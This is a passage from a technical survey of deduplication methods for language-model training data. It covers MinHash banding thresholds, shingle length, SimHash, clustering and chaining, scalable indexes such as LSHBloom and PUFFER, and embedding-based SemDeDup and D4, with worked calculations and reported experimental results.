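| 8 bands of 8 | 64 | 0.77 | 38% | 57% | 77% | 92% |

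The setting with 9,000 hash functions has by far the steepest curve. It misses fewer than 1% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8, compared with 8% for FineWeb's setting, and matches fewer pairs at 0.7. But it needs 80 times as many hash values as FineWeb's setting. At 8 bytes per value, a full signature takes 72 KB instead of 0.9 KB, which is more than the text of most web pages. Penedo and colleagues judged that the savings in computation and storage outweighed the extra uncertainty near the threshold.

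The larger setting can still be practical for a corpus the size of C4. Lee and colleagues used about 41.5 kWh to deduplicate it, less than 1% of the 5.86 MWh they estimated for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original text. They also tried 40 bands of 20 with a stricter definition of a duplicate.

A stated target similarity can be misleading. *Olmo 3*, *Nemotron-CC-Math* and *Wieszcz-XIX* all aimed at 0.8, but their chances of matching a pair at exactly that similarity range from 68% to 90%. Pairs well below the target can also match. FineWeb's setting matches 21% of pairs at 0.6 and 5% at 0.5, and a corpus may contain far more of these loosely similar pairs than near-duplicates. *RefinedGAW* used this setting to look for overlap between German academic texts and other German corpora, then computed the exact Jaccard similarity of 53,490 matched pairs, leaving out exact duplicates.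 Only 19% to 67% of the pairs reached 0.8, depending on the corpora compared. Developers who want a stricter boundary can check the exact similarity of each matched pair before removing anything.

### Misprinted settings

Papers label these numbers differently, so published settings are easy to misread. Lee and colleagues use b for the number of values in each band and r for the number of bands, the reverse of the usual lettering, so they write the formula as 1 − (1 − s^b)^r, with b = 20 and r = 450. *Nemotron-CC-Math* uses the same reversed letters.

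The correct setting for RefinedWeb is 450 buckets (bands) of 20 hashes each, as given in the paper's appendix. The main text swaps the two numbers. With 20 bands of 450 hashes, the approximate similarity threshold would be 0.993. Two versions of a 1,000-word page that differ by one word in the middle would have a similarity of 0.99, and the program would match them only about 20% of the time. It would almost never match pages with a similarity of 0.8.

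Some published probabilities are also wrong, including two that understate how often the method catches near-duplicates. Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*, used 40 bands of 20 hashes and reported a 92.5% chance of matching two documents with a similarity of 0.9, but the formula gives 99.4%. *SomaliWeb v1* used 16 bands of 4 and reported 98.4% at a similarity of 0.8, where the formula gives 99.98%.

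### A template page with three words changed

Templated pages are typical near-duplicates, and whether MinHash finds them depends on their length. Suppose two 100-word pages from the same template differ in three words that are far from each other and from the ends of the page. Each page contains 96 five-word shingles. Each changed word belongs to five of them, so 15 shingles in each page have no match and 81 are shared. Together the pages contain 81 + 15 + 15 = 111 distinct shingles, so their similarity is 81/111, or 0.73. With FineWeb's setting, MinHash finds such a pair about 69% of the time.

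A 300-word page with the same three changes has 296 shingles and shares 281 of them with the original. The similarity is 281/311, or 0.90, and the same setting catches the pair more than 99.9% of the time.

The position of the changes also matters. If the three changed words in the 100-word page are adjacent, as in a three-word place name, they affect seven shingles instead of 15. This raises the similarity to 0.86 and the chance of a match to more than 99%.

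With shorter shingles, each change affects fewer of them. For the same three scattered changes, the similarities are:

| Shingle length | 100-word page | 300-word page |
|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 5 words | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 13 words | 0.39 | 0.76 |

Copies of a widely repeated template are more likely to be found than these figures suggest, because two pages that aren't matched directly still join the same duplicate cluster if both match a third page.

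### How many documents MinHash flagged

Lee and colleagues' version, NearDup, finds possible matches by banding, then checks their actual similarity before marking them as duplicates. It flagged 13.63% of the training examples in RealNews, 3.04% in C4 and 0.39% in Wiki-40B. Most of the duplicates in Wiki-40B were automatically generated pages, such as sports results.

The RealNews figure is high even though the developers had already removed articles whose first 100 characters matched. Many of the remaining duplicates were the same story on several news sites, and others came from templates. Son and colleagues give the example of two articles about company profits that open with the same sentences but name different companies. Because the name appears within the first 100 characters, the openings have different hashes, but the articles share most of their five-word shingles.

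### Choosing the shingle length

Longer shingles are less likely to match by chance on ordinary phrases, but a few edits can change most of them. FineWeb uses five-word shingles. *SlimPajama-DC* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes a corpus that uses 13-word shingles and a target similarity of 0.8.

The best shingle length depends on the text. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) compared shingles of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 15 words on news articles, computing the overlap between articles directly. Three-word shingles produced the groups that best matched a reference grouping. This supports using short shingles to find altered copies of news stories, but the experiment didn't involve training a language model.

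A similarity of 0.8 means something different for each shingle length. If isolated word changes affect a share x of the shingles in each document, then

J = (1 − x)/(1 + x)

One change about every 117 words affects 11% of 13-word shingles, giving J = 0.8, but only 4% of five-word shingles, giving J = 0.92. With one change about every 30 words, J is 0.4 for 13-word shingles and 0.72 for five-word shingles. For this kind of editing, a threshold of 0.4 with 13-word shingles is therefore about as strict as FineWeb's threshold with five-word shingles.

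### Zyda's comparison of two thresholds

*Zyda* (Tokpanov, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) combined seven open datasets, containing about 2 trillion tokens after initial filtering, and tested thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8 with 13-word shingles. The 0.8 threshold used 9 bands of 13 hashes and left 1.5 trillion tokens. The 0.4 threshold used 32 bands of 4 hashes and left 1.3 trillion.

At the 0.8 threshold, most matched documents looked almost the same. At 0.4, the team also found copies of the same scientific paper in two formats, especially between the arXiv and peS2o collections. They kept the peS2o copy when both collections contained a paper, so the arXiv part shrank from 24.3 billion tokens to 19.5 billion at 0.8 and to 4.7 billion at 0.4.

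They then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens from each version. The model trained on the 0.4 version scored slightly higher on average, though not on every benchmark, and they released that version as their main dataset. This is only weak evidence for the lower threshold, because few surviving duplicates would have appeared twice in the training text. As in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, each model was trained on a small part of its corpus, here less than 4%.

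The 0.8 setting was also stricter than a true threshold of 0.8. With 9 bands of 13, the banding formula gives only a 40% chance of matching a pair whose similarity is exactly 0.8, and an approximate threshold of 0.84. Tokpanov and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 3.3%, but this appears to be the area between the actual curve and a perfect cut-off, not the share of duplicates missed. If duplicates were spread evenly between similarities of 0.8 and 1, the setting would miss about 17% of them. The experiment therefore compared a fairly moderate threshold with a very strict one.

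### Other languages and scanned text

To build word shingles, a program must know where words begin and end. Spaces are a good guide in English, but Chinese, Japanese and many Southeast Asian languages don't put them between words. If a program splits such text at spaces, a "word" may be a whole sentence, and changing one character alters every shingle that includes that sentence.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, applied FineWeb's shingle length and banding to more than 1,000 languages. When they couldn't find a word-splitting program for a language, they used the one for the most closely related language that had one. Even with the same settings, the benefit of deduplication varied greatly between the nine languages in which they trained test models, with no clear relation to how much text a language had.

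Character shingles don't require finding word boundaries. Okazaki and colleagues used five-character shingles for Japanese and reduced their corpus from 646 million pages to 186 million. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) used the same length and FineWeb's banding on a multilingual corpus. Five characters contain more information in some scripts than in others. A Japanese character can be a whole word, while five English characters may be only part of one, so unrelated English pages share many more five-character shingles than unrelated Japanese pages do. *Nemotron-CC-Math* used 24-character shingles, which span roughly four or five English words.

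Errors in scanned text can also make copies harder to detect. Suppose text-recognition software misreads 2% of the words in each of two scans, at different places. About 4% of the words then differ between the scans, and a five-word shingle is the same in both with probability 0.96⁵, or about 0.82. The two texts have a similarity of only 0.69, although the printed pages are identical. *Wieszcz-XIX*, whose Polish texts include many scanned books and newspapers, found only 411 duplicate clusters among 298,102 documents. Most were repeated uploads of the same scan or newspaper issues with more than one catalogue number. The corpus may still contain many repeated works, because different printings of a book may also differ in spelling, which makes them harder to find.

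### Matching the threshold to the purpose

Developers can also set different thresholds for different uses. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers removed a post-training task as a duplicate of another training task only if their Jaccard similarity was at least 0.95. They lowered the threshold to 0.80 when the other task belonged to an evaluation. Removing a useful training task by mistake does little harm, but keeping one that resembles a test question can inflate the model's score on that test.

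Lowering the threshold can still leave some matches undetected. *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents can all have low Jaccard similarity. For pretraining, a low threshold also risks removing separate documents that share standard wording, such as two court rulings that quote the same law.

### SimHash

The main alternative to MinHash for finding near-duplicates is SimHash, which reduces a whole document to one short string of bits, often 64. *DotHash* (2023) credits the method to the computer scientist Moses Charikar. A program computes it as follows:

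1. Extract features from the document, such as words or shingles, and give each a weight.
2. Set up one counter for each bit of the result, starting at 0.
3. Hash each feature to a string of bits. For every 1, add the feature's weight to the corresponding counter, and for every 0, subtract it.
4. Write a 1 for each counter that ends above 0 and a 0 for each of the others.

Changing a few features out of many shifts the counters only slightly, so most bits stay the same. The expected share of bits that differ between two documents is θ/π, where θ is the angle in radians between their feature vectors. SimHash therefore estimates cosine similarity rather than Jaccard similarity. *Cloaker Catcher* (2017) used SimHash to detect websites that show search engines different content from what visitors see. It warns that SimHash is unstable for documents with few features, where one change can alter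 many bits.

SimHash became popular because Manku and colleagues found a fast way to search a large collection for strings that differ in only a few bits, and Google adopted it for its web crawler. ROOTS, a multilingual pretraining corpus, used SimHash with six-word shingles.

A limit of a few bits can be strict for short pages. The two 100-word template pages share 81 of their 96 shingles, so with equal weights their cosine similarity is 81/96, or 0.84. The angle between their vectors is about 32 degrees, so the pages differ in about 12 of 64 bits on average. The 300-word pages still differ in six or seven bits. Allowing that many differences makes the search much slower and returns more unrelated documents.

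*In Defense of MinHash Over SimHash* (2014) showed mathematically and experimentally that MinHash is the better form of locality-sensitive hashing for sets, such as sets of shingles, even when the aim is to find documents with high cosine similarity. SimHash still takes less space, since a 64-bit fingerprint takes 8 bytes and FineWeb's 112 MinHash values take about 900.

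## From matching pairs to a cleaned corpus

Banding produces candidate pairs of documents whose signatures agree on at least one whole band. A pipeline still has to decide which candidates are duplicates, group those into clusters and choose one document from each cluster to keep. It also has to store all the bands, sometimes for billions of documents.

### Checking candidate pairs

Lee and colleagues checked each candidate pair twice. They first computed the actual Jaccard similarity. If it was above 0.8, they computed the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of tokens into the other. They converted this distance into a similarity:

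EditSim(x, y) = 1 − EditDistance(x, y) / max(|x|, |y|)

where |x| is the number of tokens in x. A pair counted as duplicates only if its edit similarity was also above 0.8.

Edit distance depends on the order of the text, which Jaccard similarity mostly ignores. For example, a forum page might show two different 100-word posts, and a later capture might show them in reverse order. In each version, four five-word shingles span the join between the posts. The versions share all their other shingles, so their Jaccard similarity is 192/200, or 0.96. Moving a post takes about 200 edits, so the edit similarity is close to 0 and the check keeps both versions. For scattered changes, the Jaccard test is stricter. Two 100-word template pages that differ in three scattered words have an edit similarity of 0.97 but a Jaccard similarity of only 0.73, so this procedure keeps both pages too.

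*Beam Model Technical Report*, from the company Reflection, describes a pipeline with three stages:

1. Hashing removes exact duplicates.
2. A cheap MinHash search produces clusters of similar documents and a list of candidate pairs.
3. A program computes the token-level edit distance for each candidate pair. If the two documents are similar enough, it removes the one with the lower rank.

The final stage can require a lot of computation. The standard way to compute edit distance fills in a table with one cell for every pair of tokens, one from each text. Comparing two documents of C4's average length, 486 tokens, takes about 236,000 cells, but comparing two documents of 100,000 tokens takes 10 billion. Reflection's developers therefore skipped the check in some cases involving very long documents or highly repetitive clusters, and removed documents by rank alone. They accepted some false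 positives to make the pipeline fast enough to run regularly.

Comparing whole signatures takes less computation because the program doesn't have to reread the text. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* requires an estimated similarity above 0.8 across all 112 values of the signature.

Some pipelines treat every candidate pair as a match without checking it. How many false matches this produces depends on the banding. *SomaliWeb v1* uses 16 bands of 4, which select about 64% of pairs with a Jaccard similarity of only 0.5, so it needs the exact check that it performs afterwards. TxT360, the corpus behind the open model in *K2-V2* (2025), was deduplicated with 9 bands of 13 and no check. That setting matches only about 1% of pairs with a similarity of 0.6, so it makes few false matches but misses many real duplicates.

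False matches also become more likely as the corpus grows. With FineWeb's setting, a page that has a similarity of 0.6 to each of ten other pages in the corpus has a 91% chance of matching at least one of them, if the matches are independent.

### Clusters and chaining

Pipelines usually group matching documents with an algorithm called union-find:

1. Put every document in a set of its own, with itself as the root.
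2. For each matching pair, follow the links from both documents to their roots.
3. If the roots differ, link one root to the other, which merges the two sets.
4. After the last pair, treat the documents that share a root as one cluster.

In an example from the TxT360 write-up on Hugging Face, the matching pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (D, E) give the clusters {A, B, C} and {D, E}. TxT360 had 9.2 TB of matching pairs, or 1.9 TB after repeats of the same pair were removed. These didn't fit in one machine's memory, so its developers spread the work over many machines. Their program passes document numbers between matching documents in repeated rounds until every document points to the lowest number in its cluster.

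Union-find can put two dissimilar documents in the same cluster if a chain of matches links them. Suppose a university's staff page lists 100 people, one per line, and each year ten people leave and ten join. Count each line as one shingle. Versions A and B, one year apart, share 90 lines out of 110, so their similarity is 0.82 and they match at a threshold of 0.8. Version C, a year after B, matches B for the same reason. A and C share only 80 lines out of 120, a similarity of 0.67, but all three versions end up in one cluster. After ten years the page can have nobody in common with A, but if the crawler captured it every year, the pipeline still puts all 11 versions in one cluster and keeps only one.

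One false match can also merge two large clusters, so the pipeline keeps only one document instead of one from each. This problem is familiar in record linkage, the task of finding entries in different databases that refer to the same person or thing. *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora* (2026) cites a warning from that field that a false match in one round of matching can spread to others. It also cites a remedy that adds and deletes links until every pair within a cluster is linked.

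A simpler way to limit chaining is to add a second threshold, a minimum similarity for any two documents in a cluster, as *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset* (2017) does. The clusters then depend on the order in which the program reads the documents, and two similar documents can end up in different clusters.

*Olmo 3* forms the clusters first and then checks the similarities within them. In clusters of fewer than 500 documents, the pipeline compares every pair, which takes at most 124,251 comparisons. Comparing every pair in the largest cluster that Lee and colleagues found in C4 would take 31 billion. For clusters of 500 or more, *Olmo 3* therefore runs MinHash again with 200 bands of 31 hashes. By the banding formula, this matches 18% of pairs at a similarity of 0.8 and nearly all pairs at 0.9, so documents in large clusters have to be more alike than those in small ones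 before the pipeline removes one.

Cluster size seems to be a useful guide to what a cluster contains, judging by TxT360, a corpus built from 99 Common Crawl snapshots and a set of curated sources. The smallest clusters were mostly copies that differed slightly in formatting or wording. Clusters of three or more documents often held successive versions of one page, such as a staff list that had grown over the years. Clusters of 1,000 or more mainly contained templates, such as terms and conditions, warnings and disclaimers from commercial sites. Some clusters had up to a million documents.

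*K2-V2* also reports that documents in smaller clusters tended to agree on more bands, which fits this pattern. One document can represent a small cluster well, but in a large cluster the pipeline may discard details that differ from page to page. The developers illustrate these patterns with examples but don't count how many clusters follow each one.

### Choosing which document to keep

The simplest rule is to keep a random document from each cluster. This is the default in Datatrove, an open-source text-processing tool, according to *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese web pages. A random choice doesn't favour any period or type of page, but it can keep an incomplete copy when a complete one is available.

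*Wieszcz-XIX* and *SomaliWeb v1* keep the longest document instead. This makes sense for the scanned books and newspapers in *Wieszcz-XIX*, where a shorter copy may lack some pages. On the web, a copy may be the longest only because it has the most comments and advertisements.

*Olmo 3* keeps the most recently crawled copy. *K2-V2* ranks curated sources above Common Crawl, and then newer documents above older ones. The latest version of a staff list or a corrected article is usually the most accurate, but keeping the newest copy makes the corpus look newer than its text. In TxT360, clusters whose surviving copy came from snapshot 96 contained 6.4 billion duplicates, compared with 102 million for snapshot 10. An article from 2015 that is still online can therefore enter the corpus with a 2024 crawl date, which misleads anyone who uses those dates to study how the web changed.

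Reflection's developers ranked documents by source priority and quality, with fixed rules for ties. This gives the most control, but the pipeline must score documents it will then delete, and the result depends on how accurate the scores are.

### Replacing the index with Bloom filters

To find documents that agree on a band, a program usually keeps an index with one table per band. Each table records which documents have each combination of values, so every document adds an entry to every table. *LSHBloom* reports that the index for 39 million scientific papers and abstracts took 180 GB, or about 4.6 KB per document. Most of that is overhead, since a signature of 128 four-byte values takes only 512 bytes. At the same size per document, an index of 5 billion documents would need 23 TB.

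LSHBloom replaces each table with a Bloom filter, which records only whether an item has been added. For each new document, LSHBloom combines the values in each band into one number and looks that number up in the band's filter. If any filter already contains its number, LSHBloom marks the document as a duplicate. Like any method based on Bloom filters, it can keep only the first copy it reads, and it can't check matching pairs or form clusters.

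The filters also produce extra false matches. If each of b filters has a false-alarm rate of p, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm is

p_effective = 1 − (1 − p)^b

With nine bands and p = 0.00001, the program would wrongly remove about 9 in every 100,000 unique documents, or about 450,000 out of 5 billion. Larger filters can make such errors negligible. An index for 10 billion documents takes 590 GB at an effective error rate of one in 10 billion.

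The LSHBloom paper compares its method with ordinary banding on the 39 million papers and abstracts, using a 32-core machine, 128 hash functions and a target similarity of 0.8. LSHBloom reduced the running time from 14 hours to 5 and the index from 180 GB to 1 GB. Both programs are in Python, so a faster implementation of ordinary banding might narrow the gap. The paper's estimate for 5 billion documents, 30 days instead of 77, is a linear extrapolation.

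A separate accuracy test of LSHBloom used 24,956 scientific articles, including about 1,000 added duplicates. Several programs extracted the text, so copies of the same article could contain different errors. LSHBloom's best F1 score, which combines the share of flagged documents that were duplicates with the share of duplicates found, was close to that of ordinary banding. Both methods did best with a target of 0.6 rather than the 0.8 used in the speed test.

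### Moving the work to GPUs

Son and colleagues kept the check on each pair and used GPUs to speed it up. Their system, SEDD, divides the documents into buckets according to the values in each band. Most tools use so many buckets that normally only documents with an identical band share one. SEDD uses far fewer, about 4√N per band for N documents. For 30 million documents, that is about 22,000 buckets of roughly 1,400 documents each. Most documents in a bucket are unrelated, but a GPU can quickly compare the full signatures of every pair. With 16 bands, this takes about 330 billion comparisons, whereas comparing all the documents with each other would take 450 trillion.

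SEDD also moves less data than NVIDIA's NeMo Curator, which rearranges the signatures on disk so that documents in the same bucket are together. SEDD instead reads the files in order and picks out the documents for a few buckets at a time, while the GPUs work on the previous batch. This reduced data transfers from 3.45 TB to 0.40 TB on the RealNews corpus.

Son and colleagues timed three tools, each set to 16 bands of 8 hashes and a similarity threshold of 0.8. One was the tool used for the SlimPajama corpus, and they corrected errors in its code before timing it.

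| Tool | Hardware | RealNews (100 GB) | Sample of C4 (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlimPajama's tool | 64 logical CPU cores | 21,361 seconds | 26,660 seconds |
| NeMo Curator | 4 GPUs | 1,049 seconds | 1,436 seconds |
| SEDD | 4 GPUs | 135 seconds | 196 seconds |

SEDD was seven to eight times as fast as NeMo Curator. This comparison is the more informative one because both tools ran on the same GPUs.

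To measure accuracy, Son and colleagues compared the signatures of all pairs among a million news articles and flagged 289,229 articles as duplicates. SEDD missed 2.7% of these, and 0.7% of the articles it flagged were not among them. SlimPajama's tool came closer to the full comparison, even though SEDD compares documents within each bucket more thoroughly and SlimPajama's tool compares only the first document with the others.

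The number of comparisons SEDD makes is proportional to N^1.5 for a corpus of N documents, so ten times as many documents need about 32 times as many comparisons. In the three-hour run on 1.2 trillion tokens, comparing signatures took 87% of the time.

### Adding new data without reprocessing the old

Developers often add data to a corpus that they have already deduplicated. If they start again each time, 40 additions of equal size mean processing 820 batches in total instead of 40. To avoid this, Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026), in *PUFFER*, describe an index that stays on disk and grows with the corpus. Zyphra, the company that built it, argues that developers should treat such an index as lasting infrastructure. PUFFER adds each new batch as follows:

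1. Convert every band of every document's signature into a 64-bit key.
2. Within the new batch, find documents with the same key in the same band. Keep the one with the lowest ID and remove the others.
3. Look up the remaining documents' keys in the sorted lists saved from earlier batches, and remove any document that has a match.
4. Save a new sorted list of keys for each band, covering every document that survived step 2.
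5. When four lists of the same level have accumulated, merge them into one so that later searches have fewer lists to read.

With 16 bands, the keys take 128 bytes per document. The space doubles if developers want to be able to withdraw a dataset later.

PUFFER processes each band separately and never builds clusters, because common boilerplate would link huge numbers of documents. Suppose A and B share a key in one band, and B and C share a key in another. Union-find would keep only one of the three. PUFFER keeps both A and C if B has the highest ID. But if the IDs run in the order A, B, C, it removes B because of A and C because of B. It can therefore remove C even though C doesn't resemble A.

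Yang and colleagues compared PUFFER with other tools on up to a billion artificial documents, in batches of 25 million. They drew about 30% of the keys from a shared pool to imitate duplicates. PUFFER indexed the billion documents in 1.75 hours and used at most 16.3 GiB of memory. In ten hours, LSHBloom processed 600 million documents and the Milvus database processed 187 million. They stopped the test of an ordinary in-memory index, built with the Python library datasketch, because it had used 956 GiB after 174 million documents.

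These times exclude computing the signatures, which can take much longer than building the index. With datasketch, computing them took about 10,500 seconds per batch, or 117 hours for a billion documents. A faster index therefore saves little of the total time unless developers also speed up the signature computation or spread it over many machines.

In a smaller accuracy test, PUFFER made the same decisions as ordinary banding, while LSHBloom's false matches increased once its filters held more documents than they were designed for. The test used near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.9 and other documents that had nothing in common, so it measured how well each index reproduces banding but not whether banding makes good decisions. PUFFER removes documents without checking their text, and its 16 bands of 8 hashes match 24% of pairs with a similarity of 0.6.

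Yang and colleagues also ran the whole process on 2.5 billion real documents from the *Olmo 3* data pool, divided into 100 batches. It took about five hours on eight machines, including the time to compute the signatures and write the cleaned files. PUFFER removed about 2% of the first batch and about 40% of the last ones, because later batches had more earlier text to match.

PUFFER keeps the first copy it reads, so the final corpus depends on the order of the batches. A developer may later have to withdraw a dataset, for example because of its licence. Removing the dataset's keys from one band of a ten-billion-key index took between 2 milliseconds and 6 minutes, depending on how far PUFFER had merged the lists. But the documents that PUFFER had rejected as copies of the withdrawn data stay out of the corpus unless the developer processes their batches again.

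## Semantic deduplication: comparing documents by their embeddings

Exact matching and MinHash compare wording, so they can miss two texts that have the same content in different words. Semantic deduplication compares embeddings instead. In *SemDeDup*, Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) introduced the method that most later work builds on. They developed it at Meta, mostly for images, and also tested it on C4.

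### How SemDeDup works

To embed text, Abbas and colleagues used the smallest version of OPT, an open language model from Meta, with 125 million parameters. OPT reads a text from left to right and computes a vector for each token that depends on all the tokens before it. The vector for the last token therefore reflects the whole document, and SemDeDup uses it as the document's embedding. The method then has five steps:

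1. Compute an embedding for every document and scale it to length 1.
2. Divide the embeddings into k clusters with an algorithm called k-means. It starts with k points, called centroids, and assigns each document to the nearest one. It then moves each centroid to the average position of its documents and repeats the process.
3. Within each cluster, compute the cosine similarity of every pair of documents.
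4. Treat two documents as duplicates if their similarity is above 1 − ε, where ε is a small number that the developer sets.
5. From each group of duplicates, keep the document farthest from the centroid and remove the others.

A k-means cluster, unlike a duplicate cluster, contains documents whose embeddings are only broadly similar. It often has thousands of documents, and most may be too different from each other for SemDeDup to remove.

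The published code simplifies the last step. It sorts the documents in a cluster by their distance from the centroid, farthest first, and removes each document that is too similar to any earlier one, including those already removed. As in PUFFER, a chain of matches can therefore remove a document that is distinct from all those kept.

### Reducing the number of comparisons

Comparing all pairs among n documents takes about n² comparisons, or half that if each pair counts once. If k-means produces k clusters of equal size, each contains n/k documents. The total is then

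k × (n/k)² = n²/k

Comparing every pair in a corpus of 100 million documents would take 5 × 10¹⁵ similarity computations. Abbas and colleagues used 11,000 clusters for C4. If the 100 million documents were split equally among that many clusters, each cluster would hold about 9,100 documents and 41 million pairs, and comparing documents only within their clusters would take 4.5 × 10¹¹ computations in total. Real clusters vary in size, which raises the total, because a cluster ten times as large as the average takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

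Clustering also takes computation, because k-means compares every document with every centroid in each round. In this example, each round takes 1.1 × 10¹² comparisons, and twenty rounds take about 50 times as many as the search for duplicates that follows. Using more clusters speeds up the search but slows down the clustering. *D4* (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to SemDeDup, cites a rule of thumb that k should be roughly the square root of n. At that value, one round of clustering (nk) and the pair search (n²/k) need the same number of comparisons.

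Abbas and colleagues found the same trade-off on LAION-440M, a collection of 440 million captioned images. When they raised the number of clusters from 10,000 to 70,000, the time to search for duplicates fell from 2 hours 20 minutes to 1 hour 10 minutes on 64 GPUs, but the time to cluster the images rose from 2 hours 36 minutes to just over 9 hours on 8 GPUs.

### Duplicates in different clusters

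SemDeDup never compares documents in different clusters, so it misses duplicates on opposite sides of a boundary. If two centroids lie at 0 and 40 degrees, the boundary between their clusters is at 20 degrees. Documents at 19 and 21 degrees have a cosine similarity of 0.9994, but both stay in the corpus because they belong to different clusters. Documents at 5 and 19 degrees have a similarity of only 0.97, yet SemDeDup compares them and may remove one. It doesn't miss exact duplicates this way, because identical texts have identical embeddings and go to the same cluster.

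To estimate how many duplicate images SemDeDup misses by searching only within clusters, Abbas and colleagues also searched the 20 nearest clusters. With 50,000 clusters, SemDeDup found about 95% of the duplicates at a threshold that kept 63% of the images, and 89% at a looser threshold that kept 40%. A looser threshold accepts pairs that are farther apart, which are more likely to fall in different clusters. The true losses may be somewhat higher, since the estimate leaves out duplicates in more distant clusters. There is no matching estimate for text.

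MinHash can match a pair of documents in any of several bands, but SemDeDup clusters the documents once and compares a pair only if both land in the same cluster. Using fewer, larger clusters would reduce the losses, though the effect in this test was small. Going from 50,000 clusters to 10,000 raised the share found at the looser threshold from 89% to 91%.

### The threshold sets a budget

Abbas and colleagues didn't choose ε by deciding how similar two documents must be to count as the same. They first chose how much of the corpus to keep, then adjusted ε until SemDeDup left that amount. To save time, they tried two values on a tenth of the clusters and estimated the right one by drawing a straight line between the results. Suppose ε = 0.10 leaves 82% of the documents and ε = 0.20 leaves 46%. For a target of 70%, the line gives

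ε = 0.10 + 0.10 × (82 − 70)/(82 − 46) ≈ 0.13

Removing images with a similarity above 0.999 to another image kept 80% of LAION-440M. Lowering the threshold to 0.876 kept half. *SemDeDup* reports that keeping the same shares of C4 required different thresholds. *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) also set the threshold by hand to reach a target size, keeping 63% of one image collection and 80% of another.

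This procedure can shrink a corpus to almost any size, whether or not it contains many duplicates. At strict thresholds on C4, SemDeDup removed templated pages, such as placeholder pages that differed only in a person's name. At looser thresholds, it also removed Nike shoe advertisements written by different sellers. A second such advertisement adds less information than the first. Abbas and colleagues call these texts semantically redundant rather than duplicates, and compare them to photographs of two golden retrievers in different parks.

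How much redundancy to remove may also depend on the model, since *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) argues that more capable models learn less from differently worded copies. Current software leaves the choice to the user. NVIDIA's NeMo Curator documentation, *Semantic Deduplication*, gives a default ε of 0.01 (a similarity threshold of 0.99), but its opening example uses 0.07 (a threshold of 0.93) with the same embedding model. It recommends examining the distribution of similarities and trying several values of ε.

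### The 2023 experiment on C4

Abbas and colleagues trained small OPT models on subsets of C4, then measured perplexity on three sets of held-out text: one from C4, the mixed collection on which OPT's developers had tested their models, and a set of instructions with their answers. The table gives average perplexity (lower is better) for models with 125 million parameters, each trained for one pass over its data with three random seeds.

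| Training data | C4 | OPT's test texts | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full subset | 38.95 | 47.13 | 29.60 |
| NearDup, 96.1% kept | 39.46 | 47.33 | 29.79 |
| SemDeDup, 96% kept | 39.35 | 47.18 | 29.69 |
| Random removal, 96% kept | 39.51 | 47.75 | 29.95 |
| SemDeDup, 80% kept | 41.98 | 49.04 | 30.98 |
| Random removal, 80% kept | 42.16 | 50.66 | 31.65 |

NearDup is the MinHash method of Lee and colleagues. When each method removed about 4% of the documents, the models trained on SemDeDup's data had slightly lower perplexity, but the gaps of 0.10 to 0.15 were no larger than the variation between seeds. The two methods therefore performed about equally well, which isn't surprising when so few documents were removed.

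Abbas and colleagues also state that SemDeDup matched NearDup's result while keeping only 80% of the data, but their figures contradict this for a single pass. The model trained on 80% of the data had a perplexity of 49.04 on OPT's test texts, against 47.33 for NearDup, and did worse on the other two sets.

When Abbas and colleagues continued training past one pass, the model trained on 80% of the data caught up with the full-data model on instructions after 95% of the full run's computation, or about 1.2 passes over the smaller corpus. More severe pruning raised the savings to 10–15%. They compared the pruned models only with the full-data model, not with models that repeated a NearDup subset or a random one, so the result doesn't show how much of the saving came from using embeddings.

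The comparison with random removal is more informative, because both subsets had the same size. Perplexity on OPT's test texts was 1.6 points lower with SemDeDup at 80% and about 25 points lower at 20%. SemDeDup clearly removed documents that were more dispensable than a random selection. But many of them were templated pages, some of which MinHash could also have found. Abbas and colleagues ran SemDeDup and NearDup separately, so the experiment doesn't measure what embeddings add after MinHash.

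Part of the test was repeated with models of 1.3 billion parameters, but with only one run per setting. With the full data, these models had a perplexity of 46.16 on C4, higher than the smaller models' 38.95, which suggests that training had gone poorly. These results therefore provide little evidence about larger models.

### Larger gains on images

The best-known results for SemDeDup concern images. Abbas and colleagues used it to remove half of LAION-440M, then trained CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, on the rest. Training took half as long as on the full dataset, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, fell from 68.7% to 68.3%. When they kept 63% of the images, average accuracy over 24 tests rose from 54.1% to 55.7%.

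LAION had much more repetition left to remove than C4. LAION's developers had deduplicated only by URL, and 30% of the images had a match with similarity above 0.999. One k-means cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag.

The compute used for deduplication was also easier to recover with CLIP, because training passed over the data 32 times. Deduplication took 110 GPU-hours, which was less than 1% of the training compute but about 30% of the compute for a single pass. Language models are usually trained for closer to one pass.

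### D4: removing typical documents as well

Tirumala and colleagues, also at Meta, looked at what remained in web text after MinHash. They found dense clusters of templated pages about hotels, Indian villages and suspended Californian companies. A large template can attract a centroid of its own, so k-means spends clusters on templates that it could have used to separate topics. D4, short for Document De-Duplication and Diversification, removes these pages before it selects the rest:

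1. Run SemDeDup and keep 75% of the documents.
2. Cluster the remaining documents again.
3. In the new clusters, remove the documents closest to their centroids until the corpus reaches the wanted size.

SemDeDup leaves 75% of the original documents, so the last step must keep a third of those to end with 25%. This step removes documents near the centres of clusters so that the remaining ones are more unusual. It isn't deduplication, because a document near a centre may have no copy. Tirumala and colleagues tried D4 without the second clustering and found clearly worse perplexity.

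They started with five Common Crawl snapshots from 2017 to 2020, removed repeated paragraphs, and then removed near-duplicates with MinHash. About 600 million documents remained. They computed the centroids from a sample of about 100 million.

D4 also avoided a weakness of the C4 experiment, in which pruning left less text for training. To keep a quarter of the documents, D4 started with four times as much text as training required, so its model processed the same number of tokens as the baseline, which was trained on a random sample.

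### What D4 added to MinHash

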